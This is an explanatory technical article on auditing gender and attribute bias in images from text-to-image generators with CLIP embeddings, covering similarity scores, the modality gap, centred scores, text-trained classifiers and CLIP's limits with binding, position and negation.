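# Auditing attribute bias in generated images with CLIP embeddings

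## CLIP and the questions a bias audit asks

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other turns a text into a list of the same length, and the two lists are similar when the text fits the image. The similarity between the lists for a picture and the phrase "a person with glasses" therefore roughly measures how strongly the picture shows glasses, without the need to train a glasses detector.

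Researchers use such readings to audit image generators, the models inside products such as Midjourney. The prompt "a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age, skin tone or clothing, so the generator supplies these details in each image. An audit measures attributes like these over many generated images and compares the result with a reference, which may be a set of real photographs, a workforce statistic or an ideal such as equal numbers of women and men.

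### How CLIP learns

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. Training processes the image-caption pairs in batches of N. The image encoder produces N image vectors, the text encoder produces N caption vectors, and the program computes the similarity of every image with every caption, giving an N × N table. The N entries on the diagonal are for true pairs, and the rest are for mismatches between an image and a caption from another pair in the batch. The original batch size was 32,768, so each table has just over a billion entries.

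A contrastive loss then grades the table. Write $v_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $w_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and $s$ for a positive scale factor. The image half of the loss is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\,s\,v_i\cdot w_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,s\,v_i\cdot w_j}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ when the chance of picking a caption grows exponentially with its similarity to the image. The text half of the loss uses the probability of picking the right image for each caption, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce this loss, which raises the similarity of true pairs relative to mismatched ones.

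The scale factor $s$ can turn a small difference in CLIP similarity into near certainty. It is learned during training, up to a cap of 100. At the cap, if an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with a wrong one, the exponentials differ by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148.

No term in this loss represents a particular attribute. CLIP can lower the loss by using anything that helps distinguish the right caption from the 32,767 others. If most of the training pictures captioned "doctor" show men, then looking male helps identify the caption, and CLIP learns that association along with the concept.

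### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The vector that CLIP assigns to an image or a text is its embedding. CLIP rescales every embedding to length 1, so that all of them lie on the surface of a sphere (in several hundred dimensions) and only their direction carries information. The measure of match is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

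The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the denominator is 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

A two-dimensional example shows how CLIP compares a picture with a description. Suppose the image encoder gives (3, 4) for a generated picture of a doctor. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, gives the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the text encoder gives (5, 12) for "a photo of a man" and (12, 5) for "a photo of a woman", both of length 13. The picture's cosine with "man" is (3·5 + 4·12)/(5·13) = 63/65, about 0.97, and its cosine with "woman" is (3·12 + 4·5)/65 = 56/65, about 0.86. These correspond to angles of 14 and 31 degrees, so an auditor who wants a label would choose "man". Doubling the image vector to (6, 8) would leave both cosines unchanged.

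Real similarities are less tidy, partly because trained CLIP models place images and texts in separate regions of the sphere (the modality gap). There is also a limit that training cannot remove. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that if cosine similarity on such a sphere correctly captures which objects an image contains, it cannot also correctly capture which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are relative to each other, or negation. In one step of the proof, the embedding of an image with two objects has to be the rescaled sum of the two single-object embeddings, and that sum doesn't show which attribute belongs to which object. Search engines that run on CLIP accordingly return yellow coats for "not a yellow coat". In an audit, "a doctor without glasses" is therefore a poor prompt to score images against, and the embedding of a picture of a woman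 treating a man may capture a doctor, a woman and a man but not which of the two is the doctor.

### What a generator does with a prompt

Most current text-to-image generators work by removing noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. A text encoder turns the prompt into one or more vectors, and the program generates an image of pure random noise. A network trained to predict the noise in a picture then removes it over many steps, with the prompt's vectors as an extra input at each step. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so a single image reveals little about the distribution of images the generator produces for "a doctor".

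Text-to-image models often use CLIP's own text encoder. According to Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, early systems relied on CLIP alone, Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with the language model T5, FLUX.1 uses T5 and one CLIP encoder, and FLUX.2 has replaced CLIP with larger language models. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work from 2022 to 2025, describes the encoder as the first point where bias can enter, because an encoder that associates "doctor" with men narrows the possible outcomes before the model generates an image.

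It is less clear how much the encoder contributes. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's vector with an average taken over unrelated sentences, which kept only the word's identity and position. Three recent generators still produced images about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before, so the image network seems to do most of the interpretation of the prompt. The encoder could still contribute bias, because an averaged vector for "doctor" can lean male just as the original can. Where CLIP both encodes the prompt and scores the image, its associations can affect both the image and the measurement.

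### The steps of an audit

An auditor chooses prompts, samples images, chooses a reference, embeds everything, scores the attributes, compares, and interprets the result.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, found that most studies write prompts by filling a template such as "a photo of [description]" with professions, adjectives or activities. Some add counterfactual prompts that swap only the gender word. The choice depends on the suspected bias. An auditor testing whether the word "doctor" skews the images toward men must leave gender out of the prompt, while one testing whether "woman" changes the rest of the picture compares the clothes, objects and room in images of "a woman doctor" and "a man doctor".

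The more images an audit uses, the more precise its percentages are. If 82 out of 100 pictures of doctors show men, the 95% margin is about 7.5 points either way. If 4 out of 5 do, the 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 99%. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) uses 100 images for each of 20 occupations in each of four Stable Diffusion generations, 8,000 in all, spread across five phrasings of the prompt. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) is broader, covering 27 generators and every combination of 14 demographic terms, two sexes and eight occupations. It has only five images per combination but 1,120 per generator, so its results are more precise when combinations are pooled.

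A reference is easy to find for doctors, and the gap between it and the generated images can be large. *Seeing Is Believing?*, a 2025 audit of two image services, compared their pictures of specialty doctors with the National Health Service workforce in England. Men made up 82% of the pictures and 47% of the workforce, and the services showed too few women in 28 of 30 specialties. A workforce table covers only attributes that somebody has counted. To compare white coats, smiles or stethoscopes, an auditor needs photographs of real doctors. The same CLIP image encoder then processes both sets of pictures, and its text encoder processes the descriptions.

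Scoring turns each embedding into a number or a label. In the most common version, which Wu and colleagues describe, the auditor compares the image with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and assigns the gender of the closer phrase, as in the two-dimensional example above. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training examples. The label can only mean perceived gender because, as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out, a generated doctor is not a real person and has no gender identity for a classifier to get wrong.

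An auditor can then compare two percentages by subtracting one from the other. For example, 82% and 47% differ by 35 percentage points. An auditor can also compare the scores or embeddings directly, which keeps information that is lost in yes-or-no labels.

Few do. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers. Half of them used classifiers to identify people's characteristics, and eight of these relied on CLIP's zero-shot labels. Four measured associations directly between embeddings. The newer catalogue by Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, covers gender bias at leading conferences from 2023 to 2025 and lists 38 methods. Of these, 28 predict a gender and count, three compare embeddings, and seven test something further down the line, such as how often a safety filter flags pictures of women. CLIP does the labelling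 or embedding in ten of the 38. (An eleventh uses CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image fits its prompt.)

CLIP is a common tool in these audits, mostly for labelling, and recent papers still use it. *EquiSteer* (2026), which proposes a method for balancing a generator's output, computes its main measure from CLIP labels and checks those labels against two human annotators on 600 images. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) applies the embedding approach to video. Human counts of the people on screen matched CLIP's results on the direction of the bias, which is a weaker check than agreement on its size.

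### Bias, stereotype, fairness and realism

Audits most often go wrong in interpretation, because people can draw several conclusions at once from a gap of 35 points. It helps to separate four questions: whether the images differ from the reference, whether the difference is a stereotype, whether it is unfair, and whether the images look real.

Smith and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for a measured difference showing that outputs favour some groups or attributes over others, without claiming how things ought to be. That difference depends on the reference. *Generative AI in Medicine*, another audit from 2025, generated pictures for 19 medical specialties in the United States. Compared with practising physicians, the pictures significantly overrepresented women in seven specialties and underrepresented them in six. Compared with residents, the doctors still in specialist training, the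 same pictures underrepresented women in twelve. Both results are valid, so the claim that a generator is biased against women is incomplete unless it names the reference.

A stereotype is a link between a group and a role, trait or setting that the prompt did not specify, and the count for a single prompt cannot establish one. If a generator draws men 80% of the time for doctors, nurses and everyone else, it has a general male default rather than a specific link between men and medicine. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports men in 76.4% of its images overall and in 57.6% of those for historically female occupations. Men are still the majority in those occupations, which a stereotype about the jobs would not predict, so part of the skew must be a general default. But their share is also well below the overall figure, which is what a link between gender and occupation would produce. An audit that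 only generates images of doctors cannot distinguish a general default from a stereotype.

To judge fairness, someone has to say what the images should look like and defend that norm. Smith and colleagues found that authors mostly don't defend targets such as a 50/50 split. They also found papers that blur the distinction between bias and fairness, for instance by announcing a study of bias and then judging the results against census figures. That criticism is a little strict, since a comparison with a census can be purely descriptive. The census becomes a norm once the author treats matching it as the right answer.

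*Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* (2026) reports that 69% of the generated ophthalmologists were men, compared with 73% of real ones in the United States. The images were closer to gender parity than the profession is, but they misrepresented its makeup. Whether that is a fault depends, as the paper notes, on what the images are for. Luna and colleagues base their framework on the same idea, treating harm as a hypothesis to test for a particular use rather than inferring it from a metric. For example, a generator that draws men by default poses a different problem in a police sketch than in a classroom handout.

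Realism is separate from attribute bias. A generator could match the demographics of real doctors exactly but give them six fingers, or it could produce flawless photographs of men only. To measure image quality, auditors use other metrics, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Realism can still affect a bias audit, because CLIP may score an image differently merely because it was generated. When generated and photographed doctors differ in their similarity to "a person with glasses", some of that difference may come from this effect rather than from how many of them wear glasses.

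## Turning an image embedding into an attribute score

An attribute score is a single number, computed from an image embedding, that measures how strongly a picture shows an attribute such as eyeglasses. The simplest score is the picture's similarity to one phrase. Auditors also compare two phrases, measure similarity from an average instead of from zero, or train a small classifier on sentences and apply it to pictures. All of these methods take little compute, and they are better at ranking pictures than at labelling them because the score alone doesn't determine the cutoff between "no glasses" and "glasses".

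### Raw similarity and the modality gap

Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, write the similarity to one phrase as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,a)=100\times\cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(a)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a$ is a text that names the attribute, and $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. The scores fall in a narrow range, and an image can get similar scores for opposite attributes. A score of 24 for "a person with glasses" is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

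The narrow range comes from the modality gap. Images and texts lie in separate regions, so the angle between them can't vary much. Liang, Zhang and colleagues first described the gap in *Mind the Gap* (2022) and traced it to two causes. An untrained network already squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and CLIP's two encoders start out with different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature (the inverse of the scale factor $s$ in the loss).

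Later work disputes this account. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation without the suspected causes, including the separate cones. The gap still existed at the end of training, so the paper attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other candidates from the literature, including too little training and flawed training data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as common in CLIP-style models. Researchers have tried to close it in finished models by shifting one set of embeddings by a constant and by deleting the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap. According to the 2025 paper, both methods could make the model worse at its later tasks.

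For an auditor the practical question is what the gap does to a score, and a little algebra answers it. Let $\mu_I$ be the average embedding of a set of images and $\mu_T$ the average embedding of a set of phrases. Write each image as $x=\mu_I+x'$ and each phrase as $t=\mu_T+t'$, so that $x'$ and $t'$ hold whatever is distinctive about them. The similarity then splits into four parts:

$$x\cdot t=\underbrace{\mu_I\cdot\mu_T}_{\text{baseline}}+\underbrace{\mu_I\cdot t'}_{\text{phrase offset}}+\underbrace{x'\cdot\mu_T}_{\text{image offset}}+\underbrace{x'\cdot t'}_{\text{match}}$$

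The baseline is the same for every image and every phrase. The phrase offset depends on how well the phrase suits the average picture, and the image offset on how well the picture suits texts in general. Only the match depends on whether this particular picture fits this particular phrase. Here is an invented example for a generated picture of a doctor:

| | "a photo of a man" | "a photo of a woman" |
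|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Phrase offset | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Image offset | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Match | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Raw similarity | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Most of each similarity score is baseline. The picture scores higher for "man" than for "woman", but it matches both equally well, so the whole difference comes from the phrases' baselines.

Some audit tools use raw similarities anyway, because they are fast to compute. One is ViBEx, presented in *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues, 2025). The user generates 50 images for each of two prompts, such as "woman" and "man", and types in a concept to test, such as "smiling". ViBEx rescales each cosine to $(\cos+1)/2$, averages over each set of images, and divides each average by the sum of the two. It treats the result as the probability that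 the concept belongs with that prompt. If the cosines average 0.26 and 0.24, the result for the first prompt is 50.4%. An auditor can still use scores this close to one half to rank concepts, but they aren't probabilities of anything observable.

### Contrast pairs

Comparing two phrases removes the baseline and the image offset, since both are the same for either phrase. The auditor can take the closer phrase as the label, as in zero-shot classification, or use a softmax to turn the two similarities into probabilities, with the same scale factor as in CLIP's training:

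$$p(\text{man})=\frac{e^{\,s\,x\cdot t_m}}{e^{\,s\,x\cdot t_m}+e^{\,s\,x\cdot t_w}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s\,(x\cdot t_m-x\cdot t_w)}}$$

Here $t_m$ and $t_w$ are the embeddings of the "man" and "woman" phrases. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, an image with similarities of 0.26 to $t_m$ and 0.24 to $t_w$ gets a "man" probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. A probability of 90% requires a difference in similarity of only $(\ln 9)/100$, or 0.022, and 99% requires 0.046. At a scale of 1, the same similarities would give 50.5%.

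CLIP's training doesn't ensure that 88% of the pictures it scores as 88% likely to show a man actually do. The probabilities also add up to 100% across the candidate phrases, so even a picture of an empty corridor gets labeled as a man or a woman.

The choice between labels and probabilities can change an audit's main result. If the cosine similarity of each of 100 pictures is 0.005 higher with the "man" phrase than with the other phrase, labelling each picture by the closer phrase gives 100% men, while averaging the probabilities gives 62%. Determining which figure is more accurate requires some pictures labelled by people.

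A contrast pair also leaves the phrase offset in place. Write $d=t_m-t_w$ for the difference between the two text embeddings. Then

$$x\cdot t_m-x\cdot t_w=\mu_I\cdot d+x'\cdot d$$

The term $x'\cdot d$ measures how the picture differs from the average in the man–woman direction. The offset $\mu_I\cdot d$, the average image embedding projected on the text difference, is the same for every picture. The label is "man" whenever $x'\cdot d$ is greater than $-\mu_I\cdot d$, so the offset moves the threshold away from zero. In the invented example, the offset is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. An exactly average picture therefore gets "man" at 88%, and a picture has to differ from the average by more than 0.02 in the "woman" direction before the label changes.

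Part of that offset may be legitimate. If most of the pictures behind the average show men, the average ought to lean that way. The rest comes from the phrases, because whichever one lies nearer the image region gets a higher score from every picture. An auditor can separate the two only with pictures whose labels are already known. Liang and colleagues changed the size of the modality gap and found that both the accuracy and the fairness of zero-shot classification changed considerably. This fits the algebra, since moving every image by a fixed vector $c$ adds $c\cdot d$ to every comparison (before rescaling to length 1), which is another way of moving the threshold.

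Many attributes have no clear opposite to use in a contrast pair. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to detect clothes in generated images and found "not a dress" ineffective as a contrast to "a dress". Instead, they subtracted each image's similarity to an unrelated phrase, "an object", from its similarity to "a dress". To test this, they assembled groups of Stable Diffusion images with known differences in clothing and checked how well the scores ranked those differences. Rank agreement (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation) rose from 0.665 for raw similarity to 0.704 with "an object" subtracted. Subtracting "clothes" gave 0.652, lower than raw similarity, presumably because "clothes" shares content with "a dress" and the subtraction removes some of the signal.

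### The centred score

The obvious repair is to subtract the averages before measuring the angle. Kim and colleagues call the result Heterogeneous CLIPScore:

$$\text{HCS}(x,a)=100\times\cos\big(E_I(x)-C_X,\;E_T(a)-C_A\big)$$

$C_X$ is the average embedding of the real images and $C_A$ is the average embedding of the attribute phrases under study. The dot product inside this cosine is the match term. Dividing by the lengths of the two centred vectors spreads the scores over a wider range.

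Images and texts each need their own centre. When Kim and colleagues subtracted one overall average from both, the score performed much worse, probably because a common centre lies between the two regions. Images and texts then point away from it in roughly opposite directions, so the gap still dominates the angle between them.

The centred score was tested on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as bangs, eyeglasses and smiling. For each attribute, the test images were ranked by score and the top $k$ were marked as positive, where $k$ is the number of images that really have the attribute. The results were measured by accuracy and by F1, which combines the share of positive marks that are right with the share of true cases found. On 28 relatively objective attributes, the centred score reached an accuracy of 0.817 and an F1 of 0.616, compared with 0.798 and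 0.575 for raw similarity. When subjective attributes such as "attractive" were included, the centred score reached 0.794 and 0.545, compared with 0.781 and 0.515 for raw similarity.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. The method marks exactly as many images as have the attribute, so it produces equal numbers of false alarms and missed cases. An F1 of 0.616 therefore means that 38% of its marks are wrong and it misses 38% of the true cases. Together, the accuracy and F1 imply that about 24% of the labels are positive, so a program that marked every attribute as absent would be right 76% of the time, not far below the method's 82%.

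The test also provides little evidence about thresholds. Within one attribute, the phrase offset is the same for every image, so it can't change the ranking. The gain over raw similarity must therefore come from removing the image offset and from the rescaling. In a real audit, auditors don't know $k$, because $k$ is what they are trying to find out.

Centring doesn't supply the missing threshold either. A centred score of zero means that the picture is average for the set, not that it lacks the attribute. Suppose men score +0.03 on a man–woman contrast, women score −0.03, and 80% of the reference pictures show men. Subtracting the average of +0.018 puts men at +0.012 and women at −0.048, so a little noise is enough to push many men below zero but hardly any women above it. The score also depends on the list of attributes, so adding ten phrases about jewellery moves $C_A$ and changes the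 score for "beard".

For these reasons, the centred score is better suited to comparing sets of images than to labelling single ones. Kim and colleagues' SaD and PaD metrics compare the score's whole distribution in real and generated images, which requires no threshold. However, if the embeddings of generated images as a group differ slightly from those of photographs, that difference directly affects their scores.

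### Classifiers trained on sentences

A contrast pair defines a direction from only two phrases, so any difference between them besides the attribute also affects the score. Zhang and colleagues instead learned the direction from many sentences. Writing sentences about people in ties takes less work than collecting photographs of them, and because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, a direction learned from sentences can be used to score images.

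For each attribute they wrote 48 sentences with it and 48 without. "A man in a tie sitting at a table" is paired with "a man sitting at a table", and likewise for "a woman" and "a person" in 16 different contexts. They then fitted a logistic regression to the text embeddings:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for sentences with the tie and low for those without. Gender and context vary in the same way in both groups, so giving them weight does little to separate the groups. At test time, the classifier takes an image embedding instead of a sentence embedding. The published scores average the outputs of ten classifiers with different random seeds, which together take about 1.6 seconds to run on an ordinary processor.

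The classifier works much better with matched sentences. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the sentences without the attribute with random captions, rank agreement on their test differences for DALL-E 2 fell from 0.780 to 0.584. Using random contexts throughout made no noticeable difference, so the classifier can be built without knowing which scenes the pictures show. For two of the three generators, leaving out the "a person" sentences made the classifier worse at identifying which gender had more of an attribute.

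They built the classifier for an audit that avoids guessing anyone's gender. The prompts specify the gender instead, as in "a woman riding a bike" and "a man riding a bike", and the audit compares what the people wear. It covers 15 attributes (nearly all clothing), 16 contexts and three generators of the time: CogView2, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Let $f_{1j}$ be the share of pictures from "woman" prompts that show attribute $j$, and $f_{2j}$ the share for "man" prompts. The metric, called GEP for gender presentation differences, is the average size of the gap over $n$ attributes:

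$$\text{GEP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert f_{1j}-f_{2j}\rvert$$

In the neutral setting, the prompt doesn't mention clothes, and each generator made 160 images. In the explicit setting, the prompt names an attribute, as in "a man in boots standing on a skateboard", and each generator made 2,400 images. Three workers judged whether the person was wearing the item, and the majority answer was used. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

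Human labels gave a neutral GEP of 0.02 for CogView2, 0.05 for DALL-E 2 and 0.07 for Stable Diffusion. Dresses and skirts appeared more often with "a woman", and suits, shirts and slacks with "a man". Jeans appeared more often on women in DALL-E 2 and on men in Stable Diffusion. The explicit scores were higher, at 0.18, 0.12 and 0.14. All three generators failed to draw men in dresses when prompted to, and two had difficulty drawing women in ties. CogView2's low neutral score is misleading because the model drew fewer recognisable clothes on anyone, which leaves less room for a difference.

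Zhang and colleagues then compared three automatic scores with the human labels:

| Test | Raw similarity | Minus "an object" | Text-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an attribute (AUC), CogView2 | 0.812 | 0.842 | 0.865 |
| Detecting an attribute (AUC), DALL-E 2 | 0.923 | 0.930 | 0.950 |
| Detecting an attribute (AUC), Stable Diffusion | 0.860 | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| Ranking six GEP scores (Kendall's tau) | 0.47 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
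| Effect of gender relative to effect of the attribute | 0.185 | 0.147 | 0.103 |

AUC is the probability that a picture with the attribute scores higher than one without it. On this measure, the classifier is only slightly better than raw similarity. The perfect ranking in the fourth row is more striking, but it rests on only six numbers, one for each of three generators in two settings. For DALL-E 2 in the explicit setting, the classifier ordered the 15 clothing differences less well than raw similarity did (0.23 against 0.31). Both did poorly there, probably because many of the true differences were close to zero.

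The last row may matter most for a bias audit. With "an object" subtracted, the average "jeans" score differed by 0.013 between pictures of women in jeans and men in jeans, and by only 0.040 between pictures with and without jeans. Three women in jeans and one without therefore scored about the same, on average, as four men in jeans. Such a score can show a clothing difference between women and men where there is none, or hide a real one. The classifier reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

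The classifier also misjudges the size of differences. By human count, Stable Diffusion's neutral GEP is 3.5 times CogView2's (0.07 against 0.02), but by the classifier's it is only 1.2 times as large (0.045 against 0.038). The modality gap may be one reason. Training fits the constant $b$ to sentence embeddings, and image embeddings are displaced from these by $\mu_I-\mu_T$ on average, which adds $w\cdot(\mu_I-\mu_T)$ to every image's score. This shift differs between attributes. Zhang and colleagues did see uneven scales, with outputs of 0.7 to 0.8 for a detected tie but 0.6 to 0.7 for a detected shirt. They suggest normalising the scores for each attribute but leave this to future work.

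The same method can also test a generator's defaults. In a small trial with Stable Diffusion, Zhang and colleagues generated 20 pictures each of "a lawyer", "a male lawyer" and "a female lawyer", and compared suits, shirts, ties and glasses. By human labels, the lawyers of unspecified gender differed from the male ones by 0.13 and from the female ones by 0.35. The classifier gave 0.03 and 0.13, so it again ranked the differences correctly but got their sizes wrong.

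### Wording and templates

All these scores depend on the words used for the attribute, and CLIP may match those words to images the auditor didn't intend. When Eschner and colleagues searched a set of generated pictures for "a black person", the best match was a dark silhouette, and nobody in the set had dark skin. The class names in CLIP's benchmarks can be ambiguous too. ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, but the word "crane" alone fits both.

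Auditors can mistake misreadings like these for findings. After experts used ViBEx to look for gender bias in Stable Diffusion 3, Eschner and colleagues checked 20 suspected biases by generating 50 new pictures for each and running a separate face classifier on them. Most of the links to women that rested on text similarity alone didn't hold up, including "naked shoulders" and "young". By "young", the experts had meant young adults, but the generator drew children. The check did confirm all four associations that the experts had already tested by generating pictures of the concept itself, such as "a happy person". Some of the failures probably reflect Stable Diffusion 3's general tendency to draw men, but an auditor should still treat a text-similarity result as a lead to follow up.

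Context in the phrase helps. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that wrapping the class name in "a photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. Averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. The auditor inserts the attribute into each of $K$ templates, averages the text embeddings and rescales the result to length 1:

$$\bar t(a)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_T(\text{template}_k(a))}{\big\lVert\sum_{k=1}^{K}E_T(\text{template}_k(a))\big\rVert}$$

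Averaging over templates tends to cancel the quirks of any single template, but not an ambiguity in the attribute word, which appears in all of them. For example, "a photo of a black person" and "a blurry photo of a black person" can both match a silhouette.

The standard templates are also a poor fit for people. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) lists all 80, including "a tattoo of a", "the plushie", "a plastic" and "a photo of a dirty". They make sense for everyday objects, but an average that includes a plush doctor and a dirty woman may add unwanted associations to an audit of doctors. Averaging can make results worse even for objects. It did so on a set of textures and a set of pet breeds in *IDEA* (2022), which trained a model similar to CLIP and used the single template "a photo of a …" for those two sets instead.

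An auditor who averages over templates should use the same ones for both phrases of a contrast pair, so that their contribution largely cancels in the difference. Scoring all the images again under several wordings also takes little compute. If the gap between generated and real images changes sign when "a person with glasses" becomes "a face wearing eyeglasses", the gap reflects the wording rather than a difference in how often glasses appear.

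### Descriptions that similarity can't separate

Better wording won't help if the embedding doesn't hold the information. Kang and colleagues make this point with an impossibility proof. Their example for binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which object, compares a red car and a black ball with a black car and a red ball.

In the proof's simplified setting, there are no more kinds of object than embedding dimensions, no kind includes another, and one typical image and one text represent each kind. The encoders place every embedding optimally. The colours are neutral, which means that "red" is as similar to a car as to a ball, and the same holds for "black".

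Suppose that car, ball, red and black each have an axis of their own, in that order. A picture of a red car should be close to other cars and lean slightly towards "red", so it gets (0.96, 0, 0.28, 0), which has length 1. A black ball gets (0, 0.96, 0, 0.28). A picture of both should be as similar as possible to each of them and as dissimilar as possible to everything else. If the embeddings of all objects roughly cancel out when added together, the best place for it is the sum of the two, rescaled to length 1:

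$$\frac{(0.96,\,0,\,0.28,\,0)+(0,\,0.96,\,0,\,0.28)}{\sqrt2}\approx(0.68,\;0.68,\;0.20,\;0.20)$$

Swapping the colours gives a black car, (0.96, 0, 0, 0.28), and a red ball, (0, 0.96, 0.28, 0). Their sum is the same as before, so the two pictures have identical embeddings and no phrase, contrast pair or classifier can distinguish them.

The argument's weak point is the word "best". To represent content correctly, the image embedding only has to be closer to "car" than to things the picture doesn't show, and many positions near the sum meet that condition. A fifth axis could carry a small component that is positive for one pairing and negative for the other. Kang and colleagues added random deviations and found that the two embeddings stayed almost identical, but a component that tracked the pairing wouldn't be random. The argument therefore gives a better reason to expect weak binding in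 CLIP than to expect none at all.

The arguments about space and negation both depend on where a caption's embedding is best placed. "Left of" and "right of" shift the embedding of a car and a ball in opposite directions. "Beside" covers both, so its best place is halfway between them, where the shifts cancel. The caption is then no more specific than "a car and a ball", so it fits a car above a ball too well. For negation, the best place for "not a chair" is directly opposite "chair", and the best place for "not a penguin" is directly opposite "penguin". Reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", even though most pictures fit both negations.

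These limits affect ordinary audit questions. In the ideal space, the score for "no beard" is just the score for "beard" with the sign reversed, so it adds nothing. The real CLIP may do worse. Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024), in *Magnet*, suggest that the embedding of a whole sentence behaves like a bag of words, keeping the important nouns and adjectives but losing the links between them. "No beard" would then lie close to "beard", and bearded men would score highly on it. A positive description such as "clean-shaven" avoids the problem. (CelebA's attributes include "No Beard", and it is among the 28 behind the accuracy of 0.817.)

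Pictures of several people are harder to score, because the score may not show which of them wears the glasses. An audit of whether glasses go with gender therefore needs pictures of one person each, or a program that first crops each person into a separate picture. The score can also be wrong for a picture of one person. Zhang and colleagues used "standing next to a rack" as one of their contexts, and they told annotators to answer "no" for a woman standing beside a rack of dresses. A similarity score can't reliably distinguish wearing a dress from standing near one.

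Adding objects to a picture also lowers the score for each one. If a picture's embedding is the rescaled sum of $k$ perpendicular object vectors, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.5 for four objects and 0.33 for nine. Kang and colleagues found a decline in real photographs too, and once a picture held more than six to eight labelled objects, its similarity to the name of any one of them was no higher than that of random noise. A generator that places doctors in busy wards could therefore seem to draw fewer stethoscopes than one that uses plain backgrounds.

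Benchmarks show how much of this happens in practice. Kang and colleagues tested several models in 2025, including CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. Figures are percentages correct:

| Test | Chance | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | SigLIP | Similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, simple shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 39.9 |
| Binding, photographs (VG attribution) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 48.4 | 68.1 |
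| Position (WhatsUp) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 63.7 |
| Position, photographs (COCO) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 47.4 | 72.4 |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 26.3 | 48.6 |

CLIP scores at or near chance on position and below chance on binding for simple shapes. It does better on negation and on binding in photographs, which suggests that some usable information survives or that the tests can be partly solved without it. Zhuang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tried to grade generated pictures with CLIP. It gave nearly equal scores to pictures that did and didn't show the "blue apple" in the prompt, so they relied on human judges.

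The last column of the table is for dense cosine similarity maps, the remedy that Kang and colleagues propose. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small patches and computes a vector for each, and the text encoder does the same for each word or word fragment. CLIP normally compares only one summary vector for the image with one for the text. The new method instead compares every text vector with every image vector, which gives a grid of similarities with up to 30 rows for the text and 197 columns for the image. A small neural network then learns to recognise the patterns of a correct description. Words such as "left of" and "not" have no visible counterpart, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random patterns that the network can learn.

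Retraining CLIP on the same synthetic examples left it near chance on position (25.5% on WhatsUp), which supports the view that the single vector is the bottleneck, at least for that amount of training. With the maps, however, accuracy at recognizing flower species dropped from 67.7% to 43.7% for the version in the table, and long sentences remain difficult. An auditor who needs to know who in a picture wears the stethoscope may still prefer the maps. For portraits of one person and a simple attribute, the ordinary embedding is probably the better choice.

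## Comparing attribute distributions in real and generated images

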